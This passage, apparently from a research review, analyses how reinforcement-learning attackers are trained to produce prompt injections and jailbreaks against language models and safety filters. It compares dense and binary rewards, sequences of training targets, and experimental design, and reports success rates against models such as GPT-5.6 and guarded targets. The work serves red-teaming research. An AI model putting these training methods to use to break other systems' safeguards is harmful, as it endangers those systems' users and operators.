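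RL-Hammer is designed to catch those moments. It sends every attempt to both targets and rewards it with the share of targets it defeats, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Each target's score is still binary, but the average is a graded reward. While no attempt defeats the robust target, all rewards are 0 or 0.5. GRPO cancels the difference in scale between these rewards and the usual 0 or 1, so the updates are the same as if the attacker were training on the easy target alone.

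This changes with the first attack that defeats both targets. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one defeats both targets, four defeat only the easy one, and three fail completely. Their advantages are about +1.89, +0.38 and −1.13. The update now favours the transferable attack five times as strongly as each attack that works only on the easy target.

This has to happen before the attacker masters the easy target. Once every attempt defeats the easy target but not the robust one, all rewards are 0.5 and the updates stop.

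The untrained attacker had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o, as did an attacker trained only on the easy target, Llama-3.1-8B. Training on both models raised the rate to 98%. For GPT-5, training also included the smaller GPT-5-mini, and the attacker reached 72%. An attacker trained with GPT-5-mini but not GPT-5 scored 0% on GPT-5. The 72% result makes the paper's claim of at least 80% on every target slightly too strong, but the method did overcome some collapses that direct training could not.

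In one failed experiment, Wen and colleagues gave the attacker an easy reward just for using the required output format. The attacker quickly learned to follow the format but neglected the attack, even when the weight on this reward was small.

### Training against a sequence of targets

In *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026), Yin and colleagues changed the difficulty by changing the target, while keeping PISmith, the binary reward and the training tasks the same. They trained the attacker against one target, then used its weights to start training against a more robust one.

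The tasks came from AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 prompt-injection test cases. Training used only the GitHub section, which has 180 cases. The two final targets were GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. The last column gives the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded:

| Final target | Training | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | PISmith directly | 0% | 0% |
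| Luna | RL-Hammer | 0% | 0% |
| Luna | GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Luna | GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Luna | GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | PISmith directly | 0% | 0% |
| Terra | RL-Hammer | 0% | 0% |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The most informative comparison is between the two sequences that end with Luna but start with different models. Both have two stages, so the number of stages is unlikely to explain the difference between 1.4% and 87.5%. Training on GPT-4o-mini produced an attacker that beat that model but rarely succeeded against Luna. The comparison on Terra is harder to interpret because the successful sequence has an extra stage. The paper reports one result per sequence and doesn't report how much results vary between runs, but gaps this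 large are unlikely to be noise.

The RL-Hammer result is harder to interpret. Its easy target was again Llama-3.1-8B, which may have been too easy compared with GPT-5.6. Nobody has reported joint training on GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra, so the experiment does not show that training on well-chosen targets in sequence is better than training on them together.

The trained attacker can also serve as a starting point for other targets. Without further training, the attacker from the Terra stage succeeded within ten attempts on 21.8% to 95.4% of cases against six other models. The untrained attacker scored 0% on five of them and 0.2% on the sixth, Muse-Spark-1.2. Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the trained attacker's success rate against that model from 35.5% to 82.3%, without a new sequence of targets.

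### Testing the rule for choosing the next target

*Climbing the Hill* requires that the attacker already succeed sometimes against the next target. Formally, the expected share of informative groups must exceed a threshold before each stage. In practice, the researchers freeze the attacker, test it on the training tasks, and choose the most robust available target against which its average success rate is above zero.

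They report this measurement for two attackers about to train against Terra. Each made ten attempts at each of the 180 training cases. The results below are for one attempt and for ten:

| Earlier training | Before the Terra stage | After the Terra stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0% / 0% | 1.2% / 2.2% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 1.9% / 6.1% | 29.2% / 58.3% |

A success rate of 1.9% was enough to start learning, which supports the rule. But the first row does not quite fit the paper's explanation that this stage never had a signal to start from. The attacker went from no successes in 1,800 attempts to about 22, so training changed something. The attacker may have found a few very rare successes, or the entropy bonus may have moved it towards better attacks by luck. A longer run might have learned more.

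Requiring only a nonzero average can also be too weak. One success in 1,800 attempts would pass this test, but with groups of eight and 16 tasks per update, that rate would produce an informative group only about once every 14 updates. The same attacker also becomes more likely to pass as the developer makes more attempts. Requiring a minimum expected number of informative groups would avoid this problem.

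In the failed GPT-4o-mini sequence, the stage against Luna may have started with a nonzero success rate and still failed. The paper says Luna blocked "nearly all" of the earlier attacker's attempts, so a few may have succeeded. That sentence refers to GPT-5-nano, apparently by mistake. The paper does not report the success rate before this stage, or before the successful stage that moved from GPT-5-nano to Luna.

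The average also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. The 1.9% measured before the successful Terra stage corresponds to about 34 successes on 11 of the 180 cases. If every case had a 1.9% success rate, 14% of groups of eight would be informative. If only those 11 cases can succeed, at about 31% each, about 6% of groups would be informative, or roughly one per 16-task update. That rate was evidently enough here, and is a more useful benchmark for other runs than "above zero".

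By the same estimate, a training stage against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family, would start with a better signal. The Terra attacker succeeded against Sol at least once on 16.7% of the GitHub cases, and on 7.9% of attempts overall. The researchers could not afford to train against Sol, so this prediction is untested.

### Adding easier tasks

When every available target is too strong, easier tasks can serve the same purpose as weaker targets. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this on the graph puzzle where VinePPO and Rewarding Progress had failed.

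They also tried training the model to get at least one answer right in several tries, which encourages variety, but this failed too. With a weak KL penalty, large updates away from failures made the model repeat characters. A stronger penalty kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero. This fits the PISmith results, since variety helps only if some of the attempts succeed.

The remedy that worked was to mix the hard puzzles with an equal number of easier ones and train with an ordinary variant of GRPO and a binary reward. The hard graph has ten branches of ten nodes. The choice of easier graph decided the outcome:

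| Easier graphs in the mix | Learned the hard graph? |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes |
| Two branches of five nodes | No |
| Five branches of two nodes | No |
| All three | Yes |

When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check just two branches before answering. It learned to look up the answer without searching when the easy graphs had two-node branches. Neither strategy works on the hard graph. The average training reward levelled off near 0.5 both times, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

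The easier puzzle that helped required the same kind of search as the hard one. A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard graphs. By mixing in all the available difficulty levels, the researchers didn't have to guess which one would transfer. This is less certain to work for attackers, because a large collection of easy attack tasks might use up much of the budget without teaching anything that transfers.

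### When to change the difficulty and when to change the reward

If the frozen attacker already produces about one informative group per update, the developer can keep the target, the tasks and the binary reward. The most promising changes are then to preserve variety and learn more from each success, and a graded reward would risk reward hacking for little benefit.

If there are almost no successes, lowering the difficulty is the better first step, provided that the attacker sometimes succeeds on an easier target or task and that what it learns there sometimes works at the next level. The developer can check the first condition before training and the second after a short stage of training. The easier target could be a weaker model from the same family or the original target with one safeguard switched off. The binary reward still measures real success at each level, so the main danger is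 that the attacker will learn something useful only at the easier level. Regularly testing it against the next target would reveal this and show when to move on, before the attacker becomes too specialised.

Changing the reward makes more sense when there is no suitable intermediate step. The attacker may fail against every target the developer can query, or the gap between two targets may be too wide, with no target in between. A graded reward can then rank the failures, if the grades pass the retry test. Chen and colleagues, for example, compare candidates with earlier ones. The developer may need the graded reward for only one stage.

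## Designing a comparison of dense and sparse rewards that can give an answer

Suppose a developer trains ten attackers against one strong target, five with a dense reward and five with a binary one. The dense-reward attackers end with an average success rate of 30%. The binary-reward attackers end at 0%, and the developer finds in the logs that none of them ever earned a reward.

The reward contributed nothing to any update in the binary runs, so the untrained attacker would probably also have scored 0%. In effect, the experiment compared the dense reward with no training. It supports only the narrow claim that, at this difficulty and with this number of attempts, the dense reward started learning and the binary reward did not. A developer who has to test this target on this budget can still use that result.

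The result does not show that attackers learn better from dense rewards. Perhaps an attacker trained on the grade stalls at 30%, while one trained on the binary reward would reach 80% once it had a few successes to learn from. The experiment would still show 30% for the grade and 0% for the binary reward. Similarly, in *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker trained on the binary reward scored 0% against GPT-5.6-Luna but reached 66% after it had trained on an easier target.

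### When both rewards end with the same score

Two rewards can also tie because the task is too hard or too easy to separate them. If both final scores are 0%, learning never began with either reward, so the tie doesn't show which one would train an agent better. If both are near 100%, the scores are too close to the maximum to differ by much.

Prakash and Buvanesh's graph puzzles produced both kinds of tie, since every method failed on the hard graph and learned the small one. Plain GRPO solved a graph of intermediate size, but the method that rewards getting at least one answer right in several tries did not.

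A tie at zero is more informative if the developer has also logged the average grade. If the grade rose throughout while success stayed at zero, the attacker learned what the grade measures, but that did not help it succeed. For a tie near 100%, the developer can compare how many attempts the attacker needed under each reward to reach a lower success rate, such as 50%.

### Conditions for a valid comparison

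| Condition | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The binary runs contain some successes | Mistaking a reward that never arrived for one that teaches badly |
| Neither reward defines the success measure | Counting a high grade as a success |
| Both rewards draw on the same information | Crediting density for what the scorer knew |
| Both have the same budget | Crediting the reward for extra computation |
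| Each reward has its own tuned learning rate | Mistaking a bad setting for a bad reward |
| The binary threshold has a stated reason | Making the binary reward fail by choosing a strict cut-off |
| There are enough runs | Mistaking luck for a difference |

The number of informative groups in each run shows whether the binary runs had anything to learn from. One or two would satisfy the first condition, but a useful comparison needs dozens, spread over several tasks.

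Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. They describe a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first was credited with a goal if at least one of 392 replies succeeded, while the second got only one reply per goal. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two scores are weak evidence of which method is better. In an experiment on rewards, both attackers need the same number of attempts per task. If the developer reports success within ten attempts, the untrained attacker should also get ten.

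Using the same judge for both attackers is not enough either, because its errors can differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes the judge passes, and f is the share of failures it wrongly passes. Suppose both attackers truly succeed 10% of the time and t is 0.9 for each. If f is 2% for the binary-reward attacker and 12% for the dense-reward attacker, the judge reports 10.8% and 19.8%. The difference is likely to run in this direction, because training on a judge's grades rewards whatever fools that judge, and similar judges may share its weaknesses. People can label a random sample from each attacker to estimate t and f separately. The corrected rate is then (measured rate − f) / (t − f), which gives 10% for both.

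Both models in a comparison should have access to the same information. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy reached 53.8% with a binary reward for the final answer and 63.7% with a reward for correct intermediate steps. The untrained model already scored 33%, so there were plenty of successes for the binary reward to reinforce. The step reward compares each calculation with a worked solution, while the binary reward uses only the final answer. The ten-point difference could therefore come from the worked solutions rather than from the density of the reward. Fine-tuning both models on the worked solutions before reinforcement learning would be one way to separate these explanations.

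An experiment on attackers can have the same flaw if someone writes milestones for every task or supplies examples of the desired output. The dense reward may still be the better practical choice, since a developer who has this information will want to use it. Researchers should then claim that the information helps, and include the time needed to write it down when they report the effort the dense reward required.

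**Tuned settings.** Palandye and colleagues also used one learning rate for every reward. A rate that suits one reward may not suit another, because rewards differ in how many groups produce an update and how noisy those updates are. Each reward should get the same number of tuning runs, on tasks excluded from the final comparison. The binary-reward agent should also be trained with the best method available. In the PISmith experiments, standard GRPO reached 5% and the improved version 87% with the same binary reward, so a dense reward that reached 60% would beat one baseline and lose to the other. Tuning should be done where the binary reward produces some successes, since no learning rate helps when every reward is zero.

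Developers often make a binary reward by applying a threshold to a graded score, and the choice of threshold can decide the result of the comparison. Suppose 20% of an untrained attacker's attempts score above 0.5 and 0.1% score above 0.9. With groups of eight and equally hard tasks, 83% of groups would be informative at the lower threshold and 0.8% at the higher one. An experimenter could therefore make the binary reward look workable or hopeless by changing only the threshold. The best reason for choosing a threshold is that it marks a real event, such as the target carrying out the action that its user did not request. If the only reason is that it is the midpoint of a judge's scale, the developer should repeat the comparison with a second threshold.

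### What a denser reward costs

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (November 2026), Singh and colleagues tested the budget condition in 1,668 training runs on six models of up to four billion parameters, using competition mathematics problems with numeric answers. They fixed each study's hypotheses and main comparisons in advance. Within a study, runs with the same random seed shared training problems and evaluation samples, so each seed gave a paired difference. The researchers counted every token a run generated, including continuations and discarded attempts, and separately measured the GPU time used for training.

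Their main dense reward estimates step credit from continuations sampled at five cuts in each solution. The table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this reward compared with ordinary GRPO, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | +1.5 | −14.3 | −7.8 |
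| 2 | 83% | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The dense reward trails at equal tokens because the continuations use so many tokens that far fewer updates fit in the same budget. The deficit is smaller at equal training time because the program never trains on the continuations and can generate them quickly in large batches. The lead at equal updates and the deficit at equal tokens come from five seeds. Twelve new seeds gave a lead of 1.0 points at equal updates and a deficit of 14.9 points at equal tokens. With three other models, the dense reward trailed by 8 to 10 points at equal tokens.

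Even the lead at equal updates depended on the training recipe. In a separate study with a higher learning rate, adding the step-level reward with a low weight changed accuracy by at most three points, and a high weight lowered it by 12.4 points.

One objection is that the token budget stopped the dense reward too early. The researchers therefore gave four variants as much training time as ordinary GRPO needed to use up its tokens, and allowed longer solutions. None of the four beat ordinary GRPO, but the two closest trailed by only 1.1 points. The original limit of 380 tokens per solution had cut off 73% of the model's first attempts, so part of the task was learning to finish within the limit, which probably favoured the method with more updates. With a limit of 768 tokens, the dense reward trailed by 6.6 points at an equal token budget, instead of 14.3.

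Another weakness is that Singh and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for each reward. Training with the dense reward might tolerate a higher rate because it makes so few updates. They did retune ordinary GRPO in another part of the study, which compared it with training on problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time. At equal tokens, this competing method gained 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another. Doubling ordinary GRPO's learning rate erased the gain on the first model. On the second, a constant doubled rate lowered accuracy by about three points, but a doubled rate that decayed to zero brought ordinary GRPO within half a point of the competing method. So when a method slightly beats an untuned baseline, a better learning rate for the baseline could have produced the same gain.

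The study tests step-level credit where successes are common. In the runs on new seeds, ordinary GRPO reached 41.2% accuracy, and the dense reward with four continuations reached 26.3%. The dense reward did worse mainly because it made fewer updates, which is a disadvantage only if the model learns something from the binary reward's updates. If every attempt and every continuation fails, the model can't learn from either reward. A grade based on milestones could still rank the failed attempts, but Singh and colleagues did not test one, so their results do not show whether a dense reward can help when every attempt fails.

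For attackers, the budget should also include calls to the target, which can use more of the budget than generating the attacks. Continuing an attempt from the middle requires new target calls, but having a judge grade a stored reply does not.

### How many runs are enough

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows that a few runs can be misleading. It reports ten training runs of a simulated running robot that differed only in their random seeds. When the runs were split into two sets of five, the average learning curves of the two sets differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

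A standard calculation gives the number of runs needed for each reward:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference the developer wants to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the standard deviation of about 5 points in *What Broke & Why*, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per reward, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes 99.

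Pairing runs by seed can reduce these numbers. The formula then loses its factor of 2, and σ becomes the standard deviation of the paired differences. Singh and colleagues' reported intervals imply a σ of roughly 1.3 to 1.7 points in two of their comparisons, so about 23 pairs would be enough to detect a one-point difference. Attackers may well vary more, especially when the first success depends on luck.

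Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that statistical tests can misstate the chance of error when the results break their assumptions. Sparse rewards are likely to break the assumption that results follow a bell curve, because some runs improve and others never leave zero. If each attempt has a 0.0001 chance of success, a run of 12,800 attempts has a 0.72 probability of at least one success. All five runs in a set would see a success only about 19% of the time (0.72⁵).

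Assume for simplicity that every run with a success reaches 60% and the others stay at 0%. The expected average is 43%, but no run ends near 43%. If the developer compares two sets of five runs with the same reward, their averages have a 28% chance of differing by 24 points or more, just because one set happened to have at least two more runs with a success.

Small samples can hide this pattern. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 250 samples to estimate each distribution of results and found that many had two peaks or a long tail. In one case, an experimenter with three runs would most likely have reported the average of the higher peak and missed the failures.

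*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) handles two-peaked results by reporting the probability that a run succeeds separately from the performance of successful runs. The same approach works for attackers. If four of ten runs with a binary reward succeed and average 60%, while nine of ten with a dense reward succeed and average 58%, the dense reward seems to make runs more likely to succeed without making the successful attackers better. The averages over all runs, 24% and 52%, don't separate these two effects.

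Comparing how many runs take off also requires a fair number of runs. With five runs per reward, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.05 for five take-offs against one, but 0.17 for five against two. Distinguishing a take-off probability of 95% from one of 72% would require nearly 40 runs per reward.

### Testing both rewards from several starting points

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied the starting success rate directly. They took a seven-billion-parameter model and one competition mathematics problem. Fine-tuning the model towards the correct answer gave them a version with a higher starting rate, and fine-tuning it away from the answer gave them one that never succeeded. They trained each version with a binary reward and with a dense reward that gave partial credit for five milestones:

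| Starting success rate | After binary reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

Someone who tested only the middle version would conclude that the dense reward is far better, but they would see no difference on either of the others. Each figure comes from 128 samples, so the gap in the last row is a single attempt.

The first row shows a tie at zero, even though the average dense reward climbed to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues interpret this rise as the model partly relearning the solution. However, a wrong answer can also earn up to 0.6, either from the five milestones combined or from a particular near-miss answer, so the model may have settled on an approach that doesn't lead to the solution.

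The experiment covers one problem, and the table gives a single result for each combination. The dense reward also used the milestones and the most likely wrong answer, so it had more information than the sparse reward. Fine-tuning created the different starting rates, so the models differ in other ways too. The version that started at 0% had learned to avoid the correct answer, which is different from failing because the problem is hard.

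The better reward can change with the starting success rate. In a simpler task, a model had to write one exact sentence, and the dense reward was higher when fewer edits would turn its output into that sentence. Starting from a success rate of about 0.5%, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 10.0% with the binary reward and 48.8% with the dense one. After fine-tuning had raised the starting rate to 14%, the same model reached 98.7% with the binary reward and did worse with the dense one. Clay and colleagues suggest that the dense reward gave too little incentive to get the sentence exactly right.

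The starting rate alone does not predict the result of a binary reward, either. With a binary reward, a different model rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the sentence task, while the mathematics model rose from 3.9% to only 10.2%. A developer therefore has to run both rewards on each target.

### A complete design

The following design keeps the attacker the same and varies the target. The developer chooses four targets, for example one model with different numbers of safeguards switched on, and measures the untrained attacker's success rate on the training tasks for each. Every run has 12,800 attempts, in 1,600 groups of eight. If all tasks are equally hard and the attacker does not improve, a binary run should contain:

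| Starting success rate | Successes | Informative groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,560 | 1,332 |
| 2% | 256 | 239 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 13 |
| Below 0.01% | At most about 1 | At most about 1 |

The 20% target shows whether the dense reward still helps when successes are plentiful. The 2% target is best for comparing how well the attacker learns from each reward, because it succeeds often enough to learn from the binary reward and still has plenty of room to improve. The two harder targets show which reward gets learning started. Confirming a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 attempts without a success, which is more than the number of attempts in two training runs.

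The developer then trains eight attackers with each reward on each target, for a total of 64 runs. Runs with either reward use the same seeds, tasks and limit on target calls, and the program also logs tokens and training time. Before the main runs, the developer tries three learning rates for each reward on separate tasks, with two runs per rate, which adds 12 runs.

A second pair of conditions also uses the hardest target, but starts from an attacker that already succeeds about 2% of the time. The developer trains this attacker with the binary reward on an easier target, then continues training copies of it on the hardest target, in eight runs with each reward. The first pair tested whether learning would start on this target, and the second compares how well attackers learn from each reward once successes occur. The starting attacker should not come from the dense-reward runs, because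 it would already have adapted to the grade. Using two or three different starting attackers would be better, since all copies of one attacker share its peculiarities.

The last eight runs are a control. They use the 0.1% target and the dense reward, but the program randomly reassigns the grades within each group. This keeps the updates about as large but makes the ranking meaningless. The control is useful because updates can change performance even when the reward contains no information. In Clay and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, one model's mathematics scores rose when it trained only on mathematics problems, while another model's score on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%.

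The design takes 100 runs and 1.28 million training attempts. Every run also needs evaluation on held-out tasks, with a success check that neither reward uses. Four evaluations per run, of 1,000 attempts each, would add about 30% to the number of attempts. The final result comes from the evaluation at the end of the budget, because picking each run's best checkpoint would favour the reward with more erratic results. The developer also decides in advance what counts as taking off, such as a final success rate above 5% on the two harder targets.

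With eight runs per reward, a developer can detect an average difference of about 7 points if the standard deviation between runs is 5 points. They can also distinguish eight runs taking off under one reward from three under the other, but not reliably from four. A developer with less money should drop targets before cutting the number of runs per reward. The 2% target, the hardest target and the second pair are the most useful to keep, and together they need 48 runs, not counting tuning.

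### Which results permit which claims

| Result | Permitted claim | Claim that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The binary runs never see a success and the dense runs succeed | The dense reward starts learning at this difficulty and budget | Dense rewards teach better |
| Both stay at 0% | Neither reward started learning here | The rewards are equally good |
| Both stay at 0% while the grade rises | This grade can rise without producing success | No dense reward would work |
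| Both end near 100% | Either reward is enough, so cost and speed should decide | They would also tie on a harder target |
| Fewer binary runs take off, but those that do match the dense runs | The dense reward makes a start more likely | It produces better attackers |
| Dense leads on the hardest target from scratch, but not from the attacker that starts at 2% | The dense reward helps mainly with getting started | It should stay in use throughout training |
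| Dense leads on the 2% target and in the second pair, at equal cost | This dense reward teaches better on these targets | Density is the reason, unless the information was equal |
| Dense leads at equal updates but trails at equal cost | Its updates are better but not worth their price | It is the better choice on a fixed budget |
| Shuffled grades do as well as real ones | The ranking does not explain the gain | The grade identifies better attempts |

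A claim that two rewards tie needs its own test, because the measured difference can be too uncertain to show either a gain or a tie. Singh and colleagues set a margin in advance, usually 2 points, and accepted a tie only if the data ruled out a larger difference. At equal training time, their least compute-intensive continuation reward trailed ordinary GRPO by 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead. The result shows neither a loss nor a tie, because the interval includes both zero and deficits larger than the margin.

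A recommendation to start with the dense reward and then switch to the binary one needs one more experiment. The second pair starts from an attacker trained on an easier target, so it does not show whether an attacker trained with the dense reward can then learn from the binary one. Dense training may have narrowed the attacker's attempts too much for it to do so. To find out, the developer would have to switch some dense-reward attackers to the binary reward and compare them with others that keep the dense reward for the same number of target calls.

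## What published comparisons on attackers show

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of dense and sparse rewards for attackers. Its abstract names dense rewards, together with longer episodes, as the main driver of successful jailbreaks, but in the results the dense reward did better on only two of the four target models. The sparse reward did better on the other two, by wider margins.

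### A small network that chooses edits

The part of this attacker that learns is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained with PPO, rather than a language model. At each step, the network picks one of five edits to a prompt template, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a helper language model carries out the edit. The program then combines the template with harmful questions from a set of 20 and sends them to the target. Templates come from a pool that starts with hand-written jailbreaks and grows as edited ones succeed. This search is much easier than the one faced by a language model that writes its own attacks, because the attacker never has to discover a working attack from nothing and, with only five choices, even an untrained network tries every edit often.

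Both rewards use cosine similarity, which here measures how close in meaning the target's reply is to a reference answer written by a model without safety training. According to the main text, the dense reward is the average similarity, and the sparse reward is 1 if the similarity is above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The appendix gives different formulas:

dense = (highest similarity among the questions) / T

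sparse = share of questions with similarity above 0.7 and no refusal phrase

where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. Under these formulas neither reward is binary. With 20 questions, the sparse reward can take 21 values, while the dense reward ignores every reply except the best one.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each attack succeeded, with 95% confidence intervals over five seeds. The baseline sends the questions without any template.

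| Target | Baseline | Sparse reward | Dense reward | Dense minus sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8 [1.8, 25.6] | 32.4 [26.5, 38.2] | 36.8 [35.2, 38.4] | +4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0 [16.3, 33.7] | 31.4 [28.8, 34.0] | 35.2 [33.8, 36.6] | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3 [3.1, 29.4] | 63.1 [57.2, 69.0] | 46.4 [44.6, 48.2] | −16.7 |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8 [28.2, 49.3] | 59.2 [54.5, 64.0] | 49.4 [47.4, 51.3] | −9.8 |

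The lead on Llama-3.2-1B could easily be chance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the true difference lies between about −2 and +10 points. On Llama-3.2-3B it lies between about 1 and 7, but intervals from five runs tend to be too narrow, so that lead is uncertain too. The sparse reward's leads on Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya are much harder to attribute to chance. Averaged over the four targets, the sparse reward reached 46.5% and the dense reward 42.0%. The dense reward gave more consistent results, with intervals about a quarter to a half as wide as the sparse reward's.

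### A success measure built from the reward

The comparison's strengths are that both rewards use the same reference answers, and so the same information, and take the same amount of compute. Its main weakness is the success measure, which counts a reply if its similarity is at least 0.7 and it contains no refusal phrase. This is almost exactly the appendix's sparse reward. The agent trained on that reward was therefore trained on nearly the same measure used to test it, which may explain part of the sparse reward's lead.

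The paper's second measure, average similarity, uses the same score. On Qwen3-4B the sparse reward led on this measure too, by 0.65 to 0.57. If the dense reward was the average similarity, as the main text says, then it lost on the quantity it rewarded. The result is easier to explain if the dense reward followed the appendix formula, which rewards only the agent's best reply. The agent then gains nothing by improving the other 19, so its average can lag behind. In that case the difference has less to do with density than with whether the agent is rewarded for one good reply or many.

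Neither measure checks whether a reply is harmful. One reply the paper presents as a success, with a similarity of 0.93, is mostly ordinary safety advice about children and firearms. Mohammedalamen and colleagues left out language-model judges because such judges can do no better than chance on attacked models. The evidence in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes that a fair concern, but they could have asked people to label a sample of replies from each agent.

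### Do stronger targets favour dense rewards?

The researchers suggest that sparse rewards do worse against targets that refuse more often, because PPO then receives too few rewards to learn from. They also suggest that dense rewards can hold an agent back on easier targets if similarity is a poor guide to success.

If refusals were the cause, targets with low baselines should favour the dense reward. But the sparse reward had its largest lead on Qwen3-4B, whose baseline of 16.3% is below Llama-3.2-3B's 25.0%. The two baselines have wide, overlapping intervals, so their order could be wrong. More importantly, the baseline is not the agent's starting success rate, because it uses unmodified questions while the agent starts from jailbreak templates. A target can refuse most plain questions but still answer when a template is used. The paper doesn't report the relevant figure, which is how often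 an untrained network succeeds with the same templates and edits.

Both agents ended with much lower success rates on the Llama models than on the other two, which fits the explanation. But the explanation is meant to account for these rates, so they can't also be evidence of how hard each target was at the start.

Rewards were probably not scarce on any of the four targets. Even if each question had only a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, 64% of batches of 20 would contain at least one success and earn a non-zero sparse reward under the appendix formula. The true figure would probably be lower, because replies to similar templates are likely to succeed or fail together. Still, the agents trained on the sparse reward ended with success rates of 31% to 63%, so their rewards had not collapsed to zero.

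Several details of the training could have produced the differences instead. The formula in the appendix divides the dense reward by T, so with five-step episodes it is at most 0.2 per step, while the sparse reward can reach 1. Unless the program rescales advantages, PPO's fixed entropy bonus has more weight relative to the reward in the dense runs. The researchers tuned PPO on Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two targets where the dense reward did better, and report no separate settings for the two rewards. The program also uses past rewards to choose templates from the pool, so a reward could improve results by leading the program to better templates, even if the network learned nothing from it.

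In another of the paper's experiments, subtracting 1 from the dense reward at every step made the attacker worse, most clearly on Qwen3-4B. In episodes of fixed length, this lowers every total by the same amount and doesn't change which behaviour is best. If a change that adds no information can affect the results, a difference in results between two rewards isn't necessarily due to the information they carry.

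### A bonus that may rarely have been paid

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also added a one-time bonus of 10 or 20 to the dense reward when the average similarity in an episode passed a threshold. The bonus brought no measurable gain on any target, and they conclude that the dense reward was already sufficient.

The learning curves with and without the bonus may also be nearly identical because agents seldom received the bonus. The only similarity threshold in the paper's list of settings is 0.7, and agents trained on the dense reward ended with average similarities of 0.57 to 0.66. If the bonus used the same threshold, many episodes would not have earned it. A count of how often the program awarded the bonus would show whether this happened.

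### Targets behind safeguards

In a harder test, the researchers added safeguard models to check each target's prompts and replies. They used two versions each of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and limited training to 10,000 steps. The dense reward did better in every pairing of target and safeguard, and the researchers take this as support for their explanation.

This result is the most likely to involve a collapse, but it is also reported in the least detail. The paper shows only learning curves and doesn't report how often the sparse runs received any reward. Those runs may have learned slowly from a few successes or had almost nothing to learn from. In the second case, the result would show that the dense reward can get learning started within 10,000 steps with these safeguards in place, but not that it is a better training signal.

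The dense reward also fails to distinguish between blocked attempts here. The program replaces every blocked prompt or reply with the same refusal text, so two blocked attempts at the same question get the same similarity score, however close one of them came to getting through. The dense reward can help only when some replies pass the safeguards but have similarity scores below 0.7.

### AutoInject with and without its preference score

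AutoInject's attacker is a language model, and a program checks whether the target carried out the injected action. Chen and colleagues removed the preference score, GRPO training, or both, and tested each version on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded:

| Target | Attacker's weights | Without preference score | With preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
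| GPT-4.1-nano (easier) | Frozen | 90.51 | 88.32 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (easier) | Trained | 95.14 | 97.69 |
| GPT-5-nano (harder) | Frozen | 17.36 | 19.44 |
| GPT-5-nano (harder) | Trained | 25.00 | 36.57 |

With training, removing the preference score lowered performance by 2.6 points on the easier target and 11.6 on the harder one. Chen and colleagues conclude that dense feedback becomes essential when successes are rare.

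The frozen attacker serves as a control because it received feedback on its candidates in its prompt, but its weights didn't change. On the harder target, the feedback improved the frozen attacker's result by only 2.1 points. This makes it less likely that the whole gain came from the feedback model's knowledge of prompt injection, and suggests that the preference score helped mainly by improving the weight updates.

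The claim about rare successes is less certain. The banking suite has 144 tasks. If each counts as an independent trial, the gain on the harder target is between about 1 and 22 points, and the gain on the easier one could be zero. The two gains differ by 9 points, plus or minus about 11. Comparing results task by task might narrow these ranges.

The easier target also left room for a gain of at most 4.86 points, because the attacker already succeeded on 95.14% of tasks. Measured by the share of remaining failures it removed, the preference score helped more on the easier target (about half) than on the harder one (about 15%).

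The AutoInject ablation is also limited evidence about sparse rewards. The version without the preference score kept the reward for completing the user's request, so its reward was not purely binary.

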